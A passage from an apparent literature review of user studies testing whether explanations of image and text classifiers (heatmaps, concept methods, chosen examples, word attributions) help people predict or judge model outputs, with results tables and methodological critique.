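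Accuracy fell by 3.4 points with a list of words typical of chocolate-bar reviews, fell by 0.5 with SHAP, an attribution method, and rose by 0.4 with explanations written by the language model GPT-3. Each group had about 80 people, and the spread of their scores implies margins of error of roughly three points. These results rule out gains of more than about four points, which Hase and Bansal's could not. But this network was easy to predict, since participants were already 70% to 76% accurate before they saw explanations. The researchers suspect that some participants judged the reviews for themselves. The researchers balanced the two classes but don't report balancing the network's correct and incorrect outputs, so participants could have scored well by assuming the network shared their own judgments.

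### What people liked

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation they saw on a scale of 1 to 7. LIME got the highest average rating for both datasets, 4.78 for reviews and 5.36 for census records. The composite came second for census records with 5.10, although it had the smallest gain in accuracy there.

Hase and Bansal checked whether higher ratings went with more accurate predictions in the second round of the counterfactual test, where people rated an explanation and then used it. For reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to one of 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For census records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. The researchers therefore found no detectable relationship between ratings and accuracy. A useful relationship is still possible at the upper ends of those ranges, where five points per step would add up to 20 between ratings of 2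 and 6. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that there is no association.

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When their participants ranked the three kinds of explanation for usefulness, the word list, which had accompanied a fall in accuracy, came out nearly level with GPT-3's explanations, and SHAP came last. GPT-3 had no access to the network. It wrote a plausible reason for each verdict using only the review, the verdict and a description of the task.

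### Is the forward test too hard?

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples when they had to predict. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) argues that people cannot be shown enough examples to learn the task if the explanations are removed for the test, and that they then fall back on their own beliefs. The paper also criticizes the fixed order.

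Their own experiment left any explanations visible while people made their predictions. They asked 123 people to predict which words in a passage a network would choose as the answer to a question, and showed them the network's choice after each prediction. The researchers had trained one network to follow a silly rule, which was to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears. Without explanations, people predicted only 16% of this network's answers, and picked the correct answer to the question 48% of the time. With the ten most important words highlighted, they predicted 58% or 69% of the network's answers, depending on the attribution method.

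These gains are much larger than any in Hase and Bansal's table. But the researchers computed the highlights from the answer that participants had to guess, so some of the gain must come from the highlights giving that answer away. González and colleagues think that showing a fixed number of words limits this problem enough. Ten highlighted words still narrow down a whole passage considerably, though, and a person can pick one of them without having noticed the rule. The 16% may be more informative than the gains, because those people saw the network's answers one after another and still didn't notice a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

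### Editing reviews and watching the model respond

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tried to make learning easier without showing explanations during the test. It used two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so they have few firm beliefs to project onto a model. The first model was linear and 87.8% accurate, and the second was based on BERT, a much larger neural network for text, and 89.8% accurate.

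The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and ten test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then had up to three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence or change its output, while both updated on the screen. They could turn "My husband and I" into "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the stay. During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered, which updated as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so people had less time to forget. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model respond to about 225 different texts.

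Even so, explanations did not improve prediction. For the linear model, people who saw highlights guessed 54.5% of outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. For BERT, the control group scored 57.1%, and the four groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%. No difference was significant. These scores include guesses from the start of training, before anyone had seen an explanation, so they somewhat understate what people had learned by the end.

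The linear model is the striking case, because researchers often treat such models as easy to understand. It does nothing except add up weighted words:

score = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is larger the more often word j appears (with less credit for words that are common everywhere), wⱼ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. The highlights showed the actual weights, so they were completely faithful. But a review contains dozens of words, and the output depends on the total. A participant who has learned that a few particular words count towards "fake" still doesn't know what the rest of the review adds up to.

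Editing requires less, because to lower the model's confidence people only need to know whether a few words raise or lower it. With the weights highlighted, people reduced the linear model's confidence by 21.3 points in training, against 8.0 without highlights. In the test, after the highlights were removed, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues describe the test difference as significant at the 0.05 level, but their table of estimated effects gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

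For BERT, LIME did not help people edit in training or in the test. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, helped only while people could see the highlights. Participants did pay attention to the explanations. With LIME, 67% of the first words people replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words, but those edits changed the model's output less than edits guided by the other methods.

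A general description of BERT's behavior did help. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on about 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear "student" model to copy its outputs. The student matched BERT 88% of the time. They then gave participants the 20 words that the student most strongly associated with each class, and highlighted words in each review by the student's weights. In the test, with neither aid on the screen, these participants lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, against 9.2 for the control group, and flipped its output on 31.6% of reviews, against 12.4%. The estimated effect on confidence was 14.3 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9, so it would easily remain significant after the kind of correction that makes the effects of LIME and prototypes non-significant in the earlier experiment. The student's highlights without the word lists had a smaller effect, which was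 not clearly different from zero in the test.

About one in five edits used a word from the lists, in both training and the test, so people had remembered some of the words. Yet they guessed BERT's output correctly only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than people who had seen no explanations. They had learned words that would push BERT towards "genuine" or "fake", and while editing they could try them one after another until the confidence fell. But when they had to guess the output for an unedited review, most of its words were not on the lists.

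## Six heatmap methods on three image tasks

Colin and colleagues assigned each person to one condition and compared the groups, to avoid the fixed order they had criticised in Hase and Bansal's experiment. They recruited 1,150 workers on Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work.

Participants had to get five practice pictures of cats right, pass a quiz on the instructions, and in each test recognise a picture they had just studied, whose answer was still on the screen or could be reached by scrolling. The researchers excluded anyone who failed any of these checks. They analysed data from the remaining 723 people, about 240 per task and 30 per condition.

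In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs, and most of them also saw a heatmap with each image. They then predicted the network's outputs for seven new images, shown without heatmaps. They could look back at the five training images during the test, which avoids the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's students had complained about. Participants never saw the true labels for any of the images.

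Four of the six heatmap methods have already come up: the simple gradient map (which the paper calls Saliency), integrated gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM. A fifth, Gradient × Input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The sixth, SmoothGrad, reduces the speckle in a gradient map by averaging over many copies of the image with random noise ε added:

SmoothGrad(x) = average over ε of ∇f(x + ε)

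Colin and colleagues used 80 noisy copies per image.

The other two groups were for comparison. The baseline group saw only the images and the network's outputs. The control group also saw a map, unrelated to the network, of what stands out in each image. This tested whether an extra picture alone makes people more attentive.

### The three tasks and the Utility score

The first task used a network that tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Ribeiro and colleagues had used a similar network to see whether explanations changed people's trust in it, whereas Colin and colleagues tested whether people could predict what theirs would do. The second task used a network that sorts leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to notice finer details such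 as the veins or the edge. The third task used ResNet50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. It often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

The researchers balanced the images in the husky and fox tasks so that the network was right on half of them. They didn't try to control for prior knowledge in the leaf task, because few participants would know any botany.

To compare methods, Colin and colleagues defined a Utility score. After K training images, it is

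Utility-K = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them)

They measured this after 5, 10 and 15 images and combined the three results. The paper describes the combined score as an area under a curve, but the published values match a plain average. On huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three tests, an average of 82.5%. The baseline group scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. So

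Utility = 82.5 / 61.6 ≈ 1.34

A score of 1 means the explanation made no difference. The highest possible score depends on how well people do without help. The baseline group averaged 75.2% on leaves, so perfect predictions there would score only 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on huskies. The table therefore gives average accuracy first, with Utility in brackets. Bold marks a significant gain over the baseline.

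| Shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap (baseline) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network (control) | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | **84.8% (1.13)** | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | **83.4% (1.11)** | 58.7% (0.98) |
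| SmoothGrad | **74.0% (1.20)** | **85.0% (1.13)** | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | **74.9% (1.22)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5% (1.34)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on huskies is far larger than the 5.6 points that Alqaraawi and colleagues found with cats and horses. The husky network had an unusually simple flaw. One rule about the background explains most of its outputs, and a heatmap that highlights snow instead of the animal makes that rule easy to guess. (Whether people notice such a flaw in a less contrived setting is a separate question.)

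The control group did slightly worse than the baseline on huskies, so attention alone doesn't explain the gains. But a gap of three points between groups of about 30 is too small to support Colin and colleagues' inference that a wrong explanation is worse than none, especially as the control group did slightly better than the baseline on leaves.

Different methods worked best on leaves. Saliency, which did little for huskies, was among the top two. Colin and colleagues suggest that a gradient map suits thin details such as veins but breaks a large area such as snow into scattered specks that are hard to read. Grad-CAM and occlusion produce coarse maps, which suit snow better than veins. This explanation is plausible, but the differences between methods on leaves were small. Integrated gradients' gain of 8.3 points was significant, while Grad-CAM's gain of 7.4 was not.

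None of the six methods helped with foxes. A small benefit is still possible, because individual scores vary a lot. In a later version of the husky task, reported in *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the standard deviation within each group was between 17 and 24 points. With that much variation, the difference between two groups of 30 has a margin of error of about ten points. But five of the six methods scored below the baseline, so there is no hint of a benefit. An earlier ImageNet experiment by Shen and Huang had also found heatmaps unhelpful.

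### Why did heatmaps fail on foxes?

Colin and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that the fox heatmaps were less faithful to the network. They measured faithfulness with Deletion, a test that removes pixels step by step, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records how far the network's score for the class falls. A steep fall suggests that the highest-ranked pixels mattered to the network. The fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others by this measure. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the methods that helped least were among those with the best Deletion scores. Two other faithfulness metrics predicted Utility no better than Deletion did.

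The second explanation was that the fox heatmaps were too complicated to read. The researchers estimated complexity by how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG file, since a simple picture takes up less space. Simpler heatmaps went with higher Utility for huskies, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. The fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the rest.

The third was that the highlighted parts of the two foxes look too much alike. The researchers cut out the regions that each method ranked highest for each class and compared them using LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity. Across the six methods, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes, with higher scores meaning more alike.

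Colin and colleagues conclude that a heatmap shows where the important evidence is, but not which property of it matters. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the network might be responding to their width, their length or how pointed they are, and the heatmap would look the same in each case. This hardly matters in the husky task, because viewers can easily see that one background is snow and the other is grass. But when both classes have similar ears, viewers don't know which detail to compare.

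The argument is sound as a description of heatmaps, but the evidence that it explains the fox result is weaker. Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and Utility. Within single tasks, the correlation is −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes, each based on only six points. The overall figure depends heavily on the contrast between the husky and fox tasks, which also used different networks, and the fox network may have no simple rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures. Utility also has a different maximum on each task, which makes it harder to combine scores across tasks.

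Colin and colleagues also suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. One of their results counts against a fixed threshold. In the leaf task, integrated gradients had a similarity score of 0.411, as high as the highest score in the fox task, and still significantly improved people's predictions.

### Does it matter whether a heatmap is faithful?

Other studies have also found only a weak link between faithfulness metrics and human benefit. Müller cites several, and notes that scores for how well a heatmap matches the regions people choose predict that benefit no better. Giang Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 comparison of heatmaps with example images.

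*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive contributions and tends to highlight edges. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, estimated how accurate a network was on a class of images and predicted which images it would classify correctly. Grad-CAM helped them most. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best, and it did get the best scores on the mathematical metrics. Participants were equally satisfied with all three methods and trusted them equally. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods was better than no heatmap.

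Faithfulness may still matter despite these results, because heatmap methods also differ in sharpness and in how much of the image they highlight. A faithful but messy heatmap may help people less than a cruder one that is easier to read. To separate these factors, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the heatmap's accuracy and kept its appearance the same.

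The researchers used an invented classifier. Each item was a wavy line of 200 points, made from random ups and downs, with one extra bump 30 points long. The classifier answered A if the bump was a peak and B if it was a valley. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the heatmap to find the bump. The heatmap showed where the bump was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it could stay on screen during the test without giving away the answer. The researchers then shifted the highlight sideways for some groups, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump, depending on the group.

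The 200 participants each made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would give 50%.

| Share of the bump highlighted | Average accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Lowering heatmap accuracy from 100% to 70% reduced people's performance by 14.6 points, with an interval from 7.0 to 22.2, so heatmap accuracy matters when the errors are large. The effect of lowering it to 85% was unclear, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. If the six methods that Colin and colleagues compared differed by a similarly small amount, they would have had little chance of detecting it with 30 people per group. Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their experiment doesn't show whether the least accurate heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help.

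Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the rest were close to guessing. Only 12 of these 23 could describe the rule afterwards. Yet the task suited heatmaps well, because they pointed to exactly the right place and the difference that mattered was visible there. People also judged their own understanding poorly. The two groups with the least accurate heatmaps barely beat guessing, but 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heatmaps.

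### Showing the "what"

If heatmaps fail because they leave out the "what", an explanation that includes it should help with foxes. Concept-based explanations try to supply it by showing patterns that recur across many images, such as a type of ear or a patch of snow. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups those that produce similar activations. *CRAFT* (2022), whose team included all four people who wrote the heatmap study, introduced another method that splits the activations mathematically.

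CRAFT takes many crops from images that the network assigns to one class and records the activations for each crop in a table A. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, with no negative numbers, that make this error as small as possible:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a concept, meaning a set of activations that tend to occur together. U records how strongly each crop expresses each concept. CRAFT illustrates a concept by showing the crops with the highest values for it in U. It estimates how much the concept matters by varying the concept's strength and measuring how much the network's output changes. It can also draw a heatmap for each concept, so people see what the concept is and where it occurs.

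The researchers tested ACE and CRAFT on the same three tasks. With CRAFT, people correctly predicted 94.5% of outputs on huskies and wolves, a Utility of 1.53. When they saw the concepts without the heatmaps, Utility was 1.38, close to Grad-CAM's 1.34. On leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, slightly above the best heatmaps. But on foxes it scored 0.87 and ACE scored 0.78, both below all six heatmap methods.

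The remedy therefore failed on the task that had prompted it. It worked best on huskies, where people could already see what distinguished the highlighted areas. Colin and colleagues may still be right about what heatmaps lack, since crops of fox ears don't show which property of the ears matters either. The network's confusion between the two foxes may also follow no pattern that people can easily learn.

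CRAFT's scores also call for caution because the people who saw CRAFT were apparently recruited separately from those they were compared with. The published baseline figures are identical to those in the heatmap study, so the researchers appear to have reused that study's baseline group. Any difference between the two sets of participants would affect the result.

### A second team gets different numbers

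Geng and colleagues ran the study closest to a replication. They recruited 531 people through Prolific, another site for paid online studies, and kept 465. Participants again trained in three rounds and then predicted seven outputs without explanations, but the rounds had 5, 10 and 15 training images instead of 5 each. The leaf images were no longer available, so the team used images of otters and beavers. They compared their own method, VisionLogic, with ACE and CRAFT, and didn't retest the six heatmap methods.

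VisionLogic starts with the network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. It adds up the features' contributions to the predicted class, largest first, until those features alone produce the network's original prediction. It then blurs parts of the image until one of these features falls below a threshold, and draws a box around the part whose blurring caused the drop.

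The table shows average accuracy in both studies for the two tasks they share.

| Shown in training | Huskies, CRAFT study | Huskies, Geng and colleagues | Foxes, CRAFT study | Foxes, Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 68.2% | 59.9% | 85.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 68.7% | 47.0% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 60.5% | 52.2% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | – | 85.3% | – | 83.8% |

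CRAFT went from almost perfect prediction on huskies to a score below the baseline when Geng and colleagues tested it. One likely reason is that they showed all three methods as boxes on the image to make the comparison fair, which probably removed much of what CRAFT's crops convey. They also reran the methods on adapted sets of images, and they had an interest in their own method doing well. Together, the two studies suggest that a concept method's score can depend heavily on how researchers present its explanations.

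VisionLogic helped significantly on huskies compared with the baseline (p = 0.030). On otters and beavers it averaged 98.1%, against 89.0% for the baseline, but the researchers report significant differences only from ACE and CRAFT. VisionLogic's boxes mark places in an image, much as a heatmap does, though each box belongs to a particular feature. So its success on huskies doesn't show that people needed to be told "what" as well as "where".

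On foxes, people again predicted less accurately with each type of explanation than with none. This supports the original result less than it seems to, because people without explanations were already 85.7% accurate, compared with 59.9% in the first study. The network's outputs on these images must have been much easier to predict, which left little room for explanations to help.

Geng and colleagues also object to the statistics in the earlier work. The usual tests assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, and scores bunch up near that limit when people do well. Geng and colleagues instead used tests based on ranks, with a correction for multiple comparisons. Reanalyzing the earlier results this way might change which of the smaller gains on leaves count as significant, but Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on huskies would probably remain significant.

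### Other tests of concepts

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested concept-based explanations on artificial images, where the researchers knew which properties biased the network. Participants had to identify those properties rather than predict the network's outputs. According to Colin and colleagues, people did no better with concepts or counterfactual explanations (altered images that change the network's answer) than with no explanations.

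Results for text look more favourable. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted the outputs of two text classifiers with the help of a new concept method, ECO-Concept. They were 98.3% accurate on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an older concept method. The paper also reports a significant improvement over no explanation.

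But these participants saw the explanation for the same text they had to judge, so it may have revealed the answer. *ConSim* (2025) avoids this by showing the concepts and some examples first, then testing on new texts whose outputs are hidden. In its experiments, however, a language model makes the predictions in place of human participants.

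## Examples and heatmaps tested in the same experiments

The CRAFT scores and the heatmap scores apparently came from people recruited at different times, so we can't tell from them which kind of explanation works better. Yang, Vong and colleagues avoided this problem in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) by randomly assigning people from Mechanical Turk to see example images, heatmaps, both or neither. They analysed the predictions of 631 of them.

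Each participant saw 150 photographs, each with two labels, and had to pick the label they thought a version of ResNet-50 would give. One photograph showed a barn with a weathervane, and the choices were "barn" and "flagpole". The network labeled it "flagpole". Participants never learned whether their predictions were right. Most finished in about 15 minutes, or about six seconds per photograph.

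The experiment had 15 conditions. Participants saw no examples, well-chosen examples or examples of mixed quality. They saw no heatmap, a coloured heatmap or one that blurred the unimportant parts of the picture. The labels were either real or just "Category A" and "Category B". Participants without examples always got real labels, because otherwise they could only have guessed. Coloured and blurred heatmaps gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them.

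### Choosing examples as a teacher would

Yang and colleagues chose the examples with Bayesian Teaching, a method that treats an explanation as a lesson. A good teacher picks examples that will lead this particular learner to the right conclusion, which requires some idea of how the learner thinks. Here a computer model stands in for the learner, and the "right conclusion" is whatever label the network gave. The method favours sets of examples in proportion to how well they would work on that model:

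P(examples | photograph, network's label) ∝ P(learner picks the network's label | photograph, examples)

Every set contained two examples of each label. The learner model converts the images to lists of numbers and measures how well the photograph d fits with each pair. Its probability of picking the network's label is

f(d | network's pair) / [ f(d | network's pair) + f(d | other pair) ]

If the barn photograph fits the two flagpoles four times as well as the two barns, the probability is 4/5, or 0.8. Well-chosen sets had to have a probability above 0.8. To find them, the researchers drew about 1,000 random pairs from each category, enough to form a million sets.

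The same rule produces heatmaps when it selects pixels instead of whole images. A program covers the photograph with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and records the probability g(m) that the network gives the label under each mask m. The heatmap is the average of the masks, weighted by those probabilities:

heatmap = Σ m × g(m) / Σ g(m)

A pixel gets a high value if the network tends to favour the label when that pixel is visible. RISE, an existing heatmap method, uses the same formula but generates its masks differently.

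Both kinds of explanation can reveal the answer, because the program uses the network's label for the test photograph to select good examples or draw the heatmap. Participants saw the examples or heatmap while they made their prediction, so the task should have been easier than the one Colin and colleagues set.

### More errors foreseen, and more false alarms

The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the real labels, and 66 who also saw well-chosen examples and heatmaps.

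| | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 predictions | 49.83% | 55.04% |
| Network right (50 photographs) | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Network wrong (100 photographs) | 32.54% | 43.98% |

Participants without explanations usually expected the network to choose the true label, so their 49.83% accuracy wasn't the result of guessing. As the other two rows show, they picked the true label for 85% of the photographs the network got right and 67% of those it got wrong. This is close to pure belief projection, which would score 100% when the network is right, 0% when it is wrong and 33% overall. Participants also expected the network to be right more often when the two categories were easier to tell apart, as judged by seven raters. For example, someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier might more readily believe that the network can't either.

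Explanations weakened the habit, but that could mean two things. People may have become better at recognising which photographs the network would get wrong, or they may simply have become more suspicious of it. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two:

d′ = z(A) − z(B)

Here A is how often people pick the true label when the network is right, B is how often they pick it when the network is wrong, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If people become more suspicious of the network in general, A and B both fall and d′ stays about the same. Yang and colleagues don't report d′, but their averages give 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them. Averaging over people who behave differently can distort d′, and the group with explanations varied a lot. Still, the small rise suggests that explanations mainly made people more ready to expect errors, and only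 slightly better at predicting where they would occur.

The other conditions help separate the effects of heatmaps and examples. Heatmaps raised the odds of a correct prediction by about 50% when the network was wrong and lowered them by about 40% when it was right. They had the largest effect on familiar categories, where people can see that the highlighted part is a strange basis for a label.

Examples as a whole had no significant effect, whether the network was right or wrong. When it was right, well-chosen examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with mixed ones, but the difference was not significant when it was wrong (p = 0.08). Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the network got right, probably because they showed people what the two categories look like.

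The comparison with mixed examples may overstate how much the well-chosen ones helped. Yang and colleagues call the mixed examples "random", but selected them so that the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. About a fifth therefore scored below 0.2, meaning they pointed firmly to the wrong label. Part of the difference may have arisen because these examples misled people, not because the well-chosen ones helped. The mixture also makes it hard to conclude much from the finding that examples as a whole had no effect.

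Good examples probably failed on the network's errors because the learner model shares its weights with the network it is supposed to explain, so it tends to rate the same images as similar. If the network confuses a barn with a flagpole, the learner model will rate some pair of flagpoles as a good match for the barn, even though a person still sees a barn.

In a separate test, 74 people chose which of two pairs of examples had influenced the network more. They picked the well-chosen pair over a random one only 53% of the time, and over a deliberately misleading one 64% of the time. People would therefore be poor judges of which examples to ask for.

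### If the network is usually right

Two thirds of the photographs were ones the network got wrong, so the overall score gives the gain on errors twice as much weight as the loss on correct answers. Most networks in use are right far more often than that. The calculation below is not one that Yang and colleagues made, but it uses their rates. If a network is right a share p of the time, the explanations change overall accuracy by

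(1 − p) × 11.44 − p × 6.36 percentage points

For a network that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be

without explanations: 0.9 × 85.26 + 0.1 × 32.54 ≈ 80.0%

with explanations: 0.9 × 78.90 + 0.1 × 43.98 ≈ 75.4%

The explanations that raised accuracy by five points in the experiment would lower it by almost five. The break-even point is p = 11.44 / (11.44 + 6.36), or about 0.64. Even on a test with as many errors as correct answers, the explanations would raise accuracy by only 2.5 points.

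Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. For every 1,000 outputs from the same network, people would foresee 44 of the 100 errors with explanations and 33 without. They would also wrongly expect an error in 190 of the 900 correct cases with explanations, up from 133 without. About five extra false alarms for each extra error foreseen may be acceptable for medical scans but not for sorting holiday photographs.

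The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate network, and they might not. They could become less suspicious after a long run of correct outputs, although participants here got no feedback about how often the network was wrong. The experiment also narrowed the possible labels down to two, which doesn't happen in normal use.

### Follow-up studies of belief projection

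*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller experiment by a team that included four of the same researchers. It split 160 people evenly into four groups, which saw no explanation, heatmaps, well-chosen examples, or both heatmaps and examples. The network was right on 30 of the 89 photographs and wrong on 29 ordinary ones. The other 30 were "natural adversarial images", unedited photographs that people find easy but networks confidently get wrong.

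Folke and colleagues published their results as regression coefficients. Converted to percentages, these give the following accuracy for a typical participant.

| Shown | Network right | Network wrong, ordinary photograph | Network wrong, adversarial photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Heatmaps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

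Heatmaps helped more than examples on the network's errors, and adding examples to heatmaps brought no further gain. The paper reports that heatmaps helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial images, but its coefficients give a ratio closer to two. When the network was right, well-chosen examples lowered accuracy by about nine points, which undercuts the idea that examples help people predict correct answers. The larger study had found well-chosen examples better than mixed ones, but here Folke and colleagues compared them with no examples. People were already 97% accurate on these photographs, so examples had little room to improve accuracy but could still raise doubts.

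The break-even point also depends a lot on the study. For heatmaps alone on ordinary photographs, the same calculation gives a break-even network accuracy of about 86%, compared with 64%.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tried to predict what people would conclude from a given heatmap. Their theory is that people start from belief projection, then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves:

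P(label | heatmap) ∝ P(label without heatmap) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity measures how closely the network's heatmap matches the region that people consider important for that label, and λ sets how quickly a mismatch counts against the label. To measure the similarity, the researchers asked 137 people to outline the important regions, some for the true label and some for the alternative. If the highlighted part of a toaster photograph looks nothing like what people would outline for "toaster", someone who sees the heatmap should shift towards the other label.

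The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on 87 other people. Those without heatmaps picked the true label 73% of the time, although the network was right on only 30 of the 89 photographs. Heatmaps raised accuracy by about 14 points on the network's errors and lowered it by about three on its correct answers. Across photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. Some of that correlation must come from the starting beliefs, which the researchers measured rather than predicted, but the full theory fit significantly better than those beliefs alone.

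If the theory is right, people spot a network's error when the heatmap highlights an odd part of the image. Heatmaps will therefore mislead people whenever a network gets the right answer from an odd part of the image, or the wrong answer from a sensible one. Ray and colleagues had found the second problem in question answering, where people trusted heatmaps that matched where they looked themselves. In the 2022 experiment, heatmaps lowered people's accuracy on 33 of the 89 photographs.

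### Judging whether a label is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) also compared examples with heatmaps, but used a different task. Participants saw a photograph, the label a network called ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct.

This task measures whether people can tell if the network's label is right, which is different from simulatability. A bird expert could judge every bird label correctly without knowing anything about the network, and someone who could predict every label might still not know which ones were right. An explanation can therefore help on this task just by teaching people about birds. For example, in one item where the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the nearest examples showed lorikeets with a blue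 and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

The researchers analysed responses from 161 people who judged general photographs from ImageNet and 159 who judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Before each question, every group saw a definition of the label and three typical training images. One group per dataset then saw only the network's label and confidence. The other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, an extremal perturbation heatmap, a map of what stands out in the image regardless of the network, or the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph. The experiment therefore tested what the nearest examples add for people who have already seen typical ones, much as Alqaraawi and colleagues tested adding heatmaps to examples.

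On ImageNet, the group shown nearest examples was 76.1% accurate, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.4% for confidence alone. The researchers report a significant advantage over Grad-CAM and the unrelated map, but not over confidence alone. On dogs, nearest examples significantly reduced accuracy, from 61.7% to 57.2%. Many breeds look so similar that three pictures of the wrong breed can make an incorrect label seem right.

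The next table, which leaves out photographs the researchers had altered to fool the network, shows where the differences came from.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
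| Nearest examples | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Heatmaps made people slightly more trusting here, but more suspicious in the experiments on predicting outputs. One likely reason is that these participants already knew the label. A heatmap often covers the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so someone checking a label can take it as confirmation, while someone choosing between two labels has to decide which one the heatmap fits better.

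Two thirds of the photographs in this experiment had wrong labels too, counting the altered ones, so anything that made people more trusting hurt their accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results on unaltered dog photographs to match how often the network is right in practice, nearest examples went from harmful to best. People who saw them were 82.9% accurate, against 81.1% for a rule that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence. Every other group did worse than that rule. Changing the mix of photographs would also reverse the verdict on the heatmaps and examples that Yang and colleagues tested, but in the opposite direction.

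The researchers also repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. These groups are too small to establish much, but there is no sign that expertise makes up for the shortcomings of heatmaps.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with a model's help. It found that examples and LIME highlights both reliably improved people's decisions, but so did highlights on random words, so at least some of the benefit must have come from something other than the content of the explanation.

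Few experiments of this kind have tested prototypes. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only two studies that tested prototype explanations with people. In one, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the predictions of a ProtoPNet-based model reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and adding the model's explanations did not reduce it significantly further.

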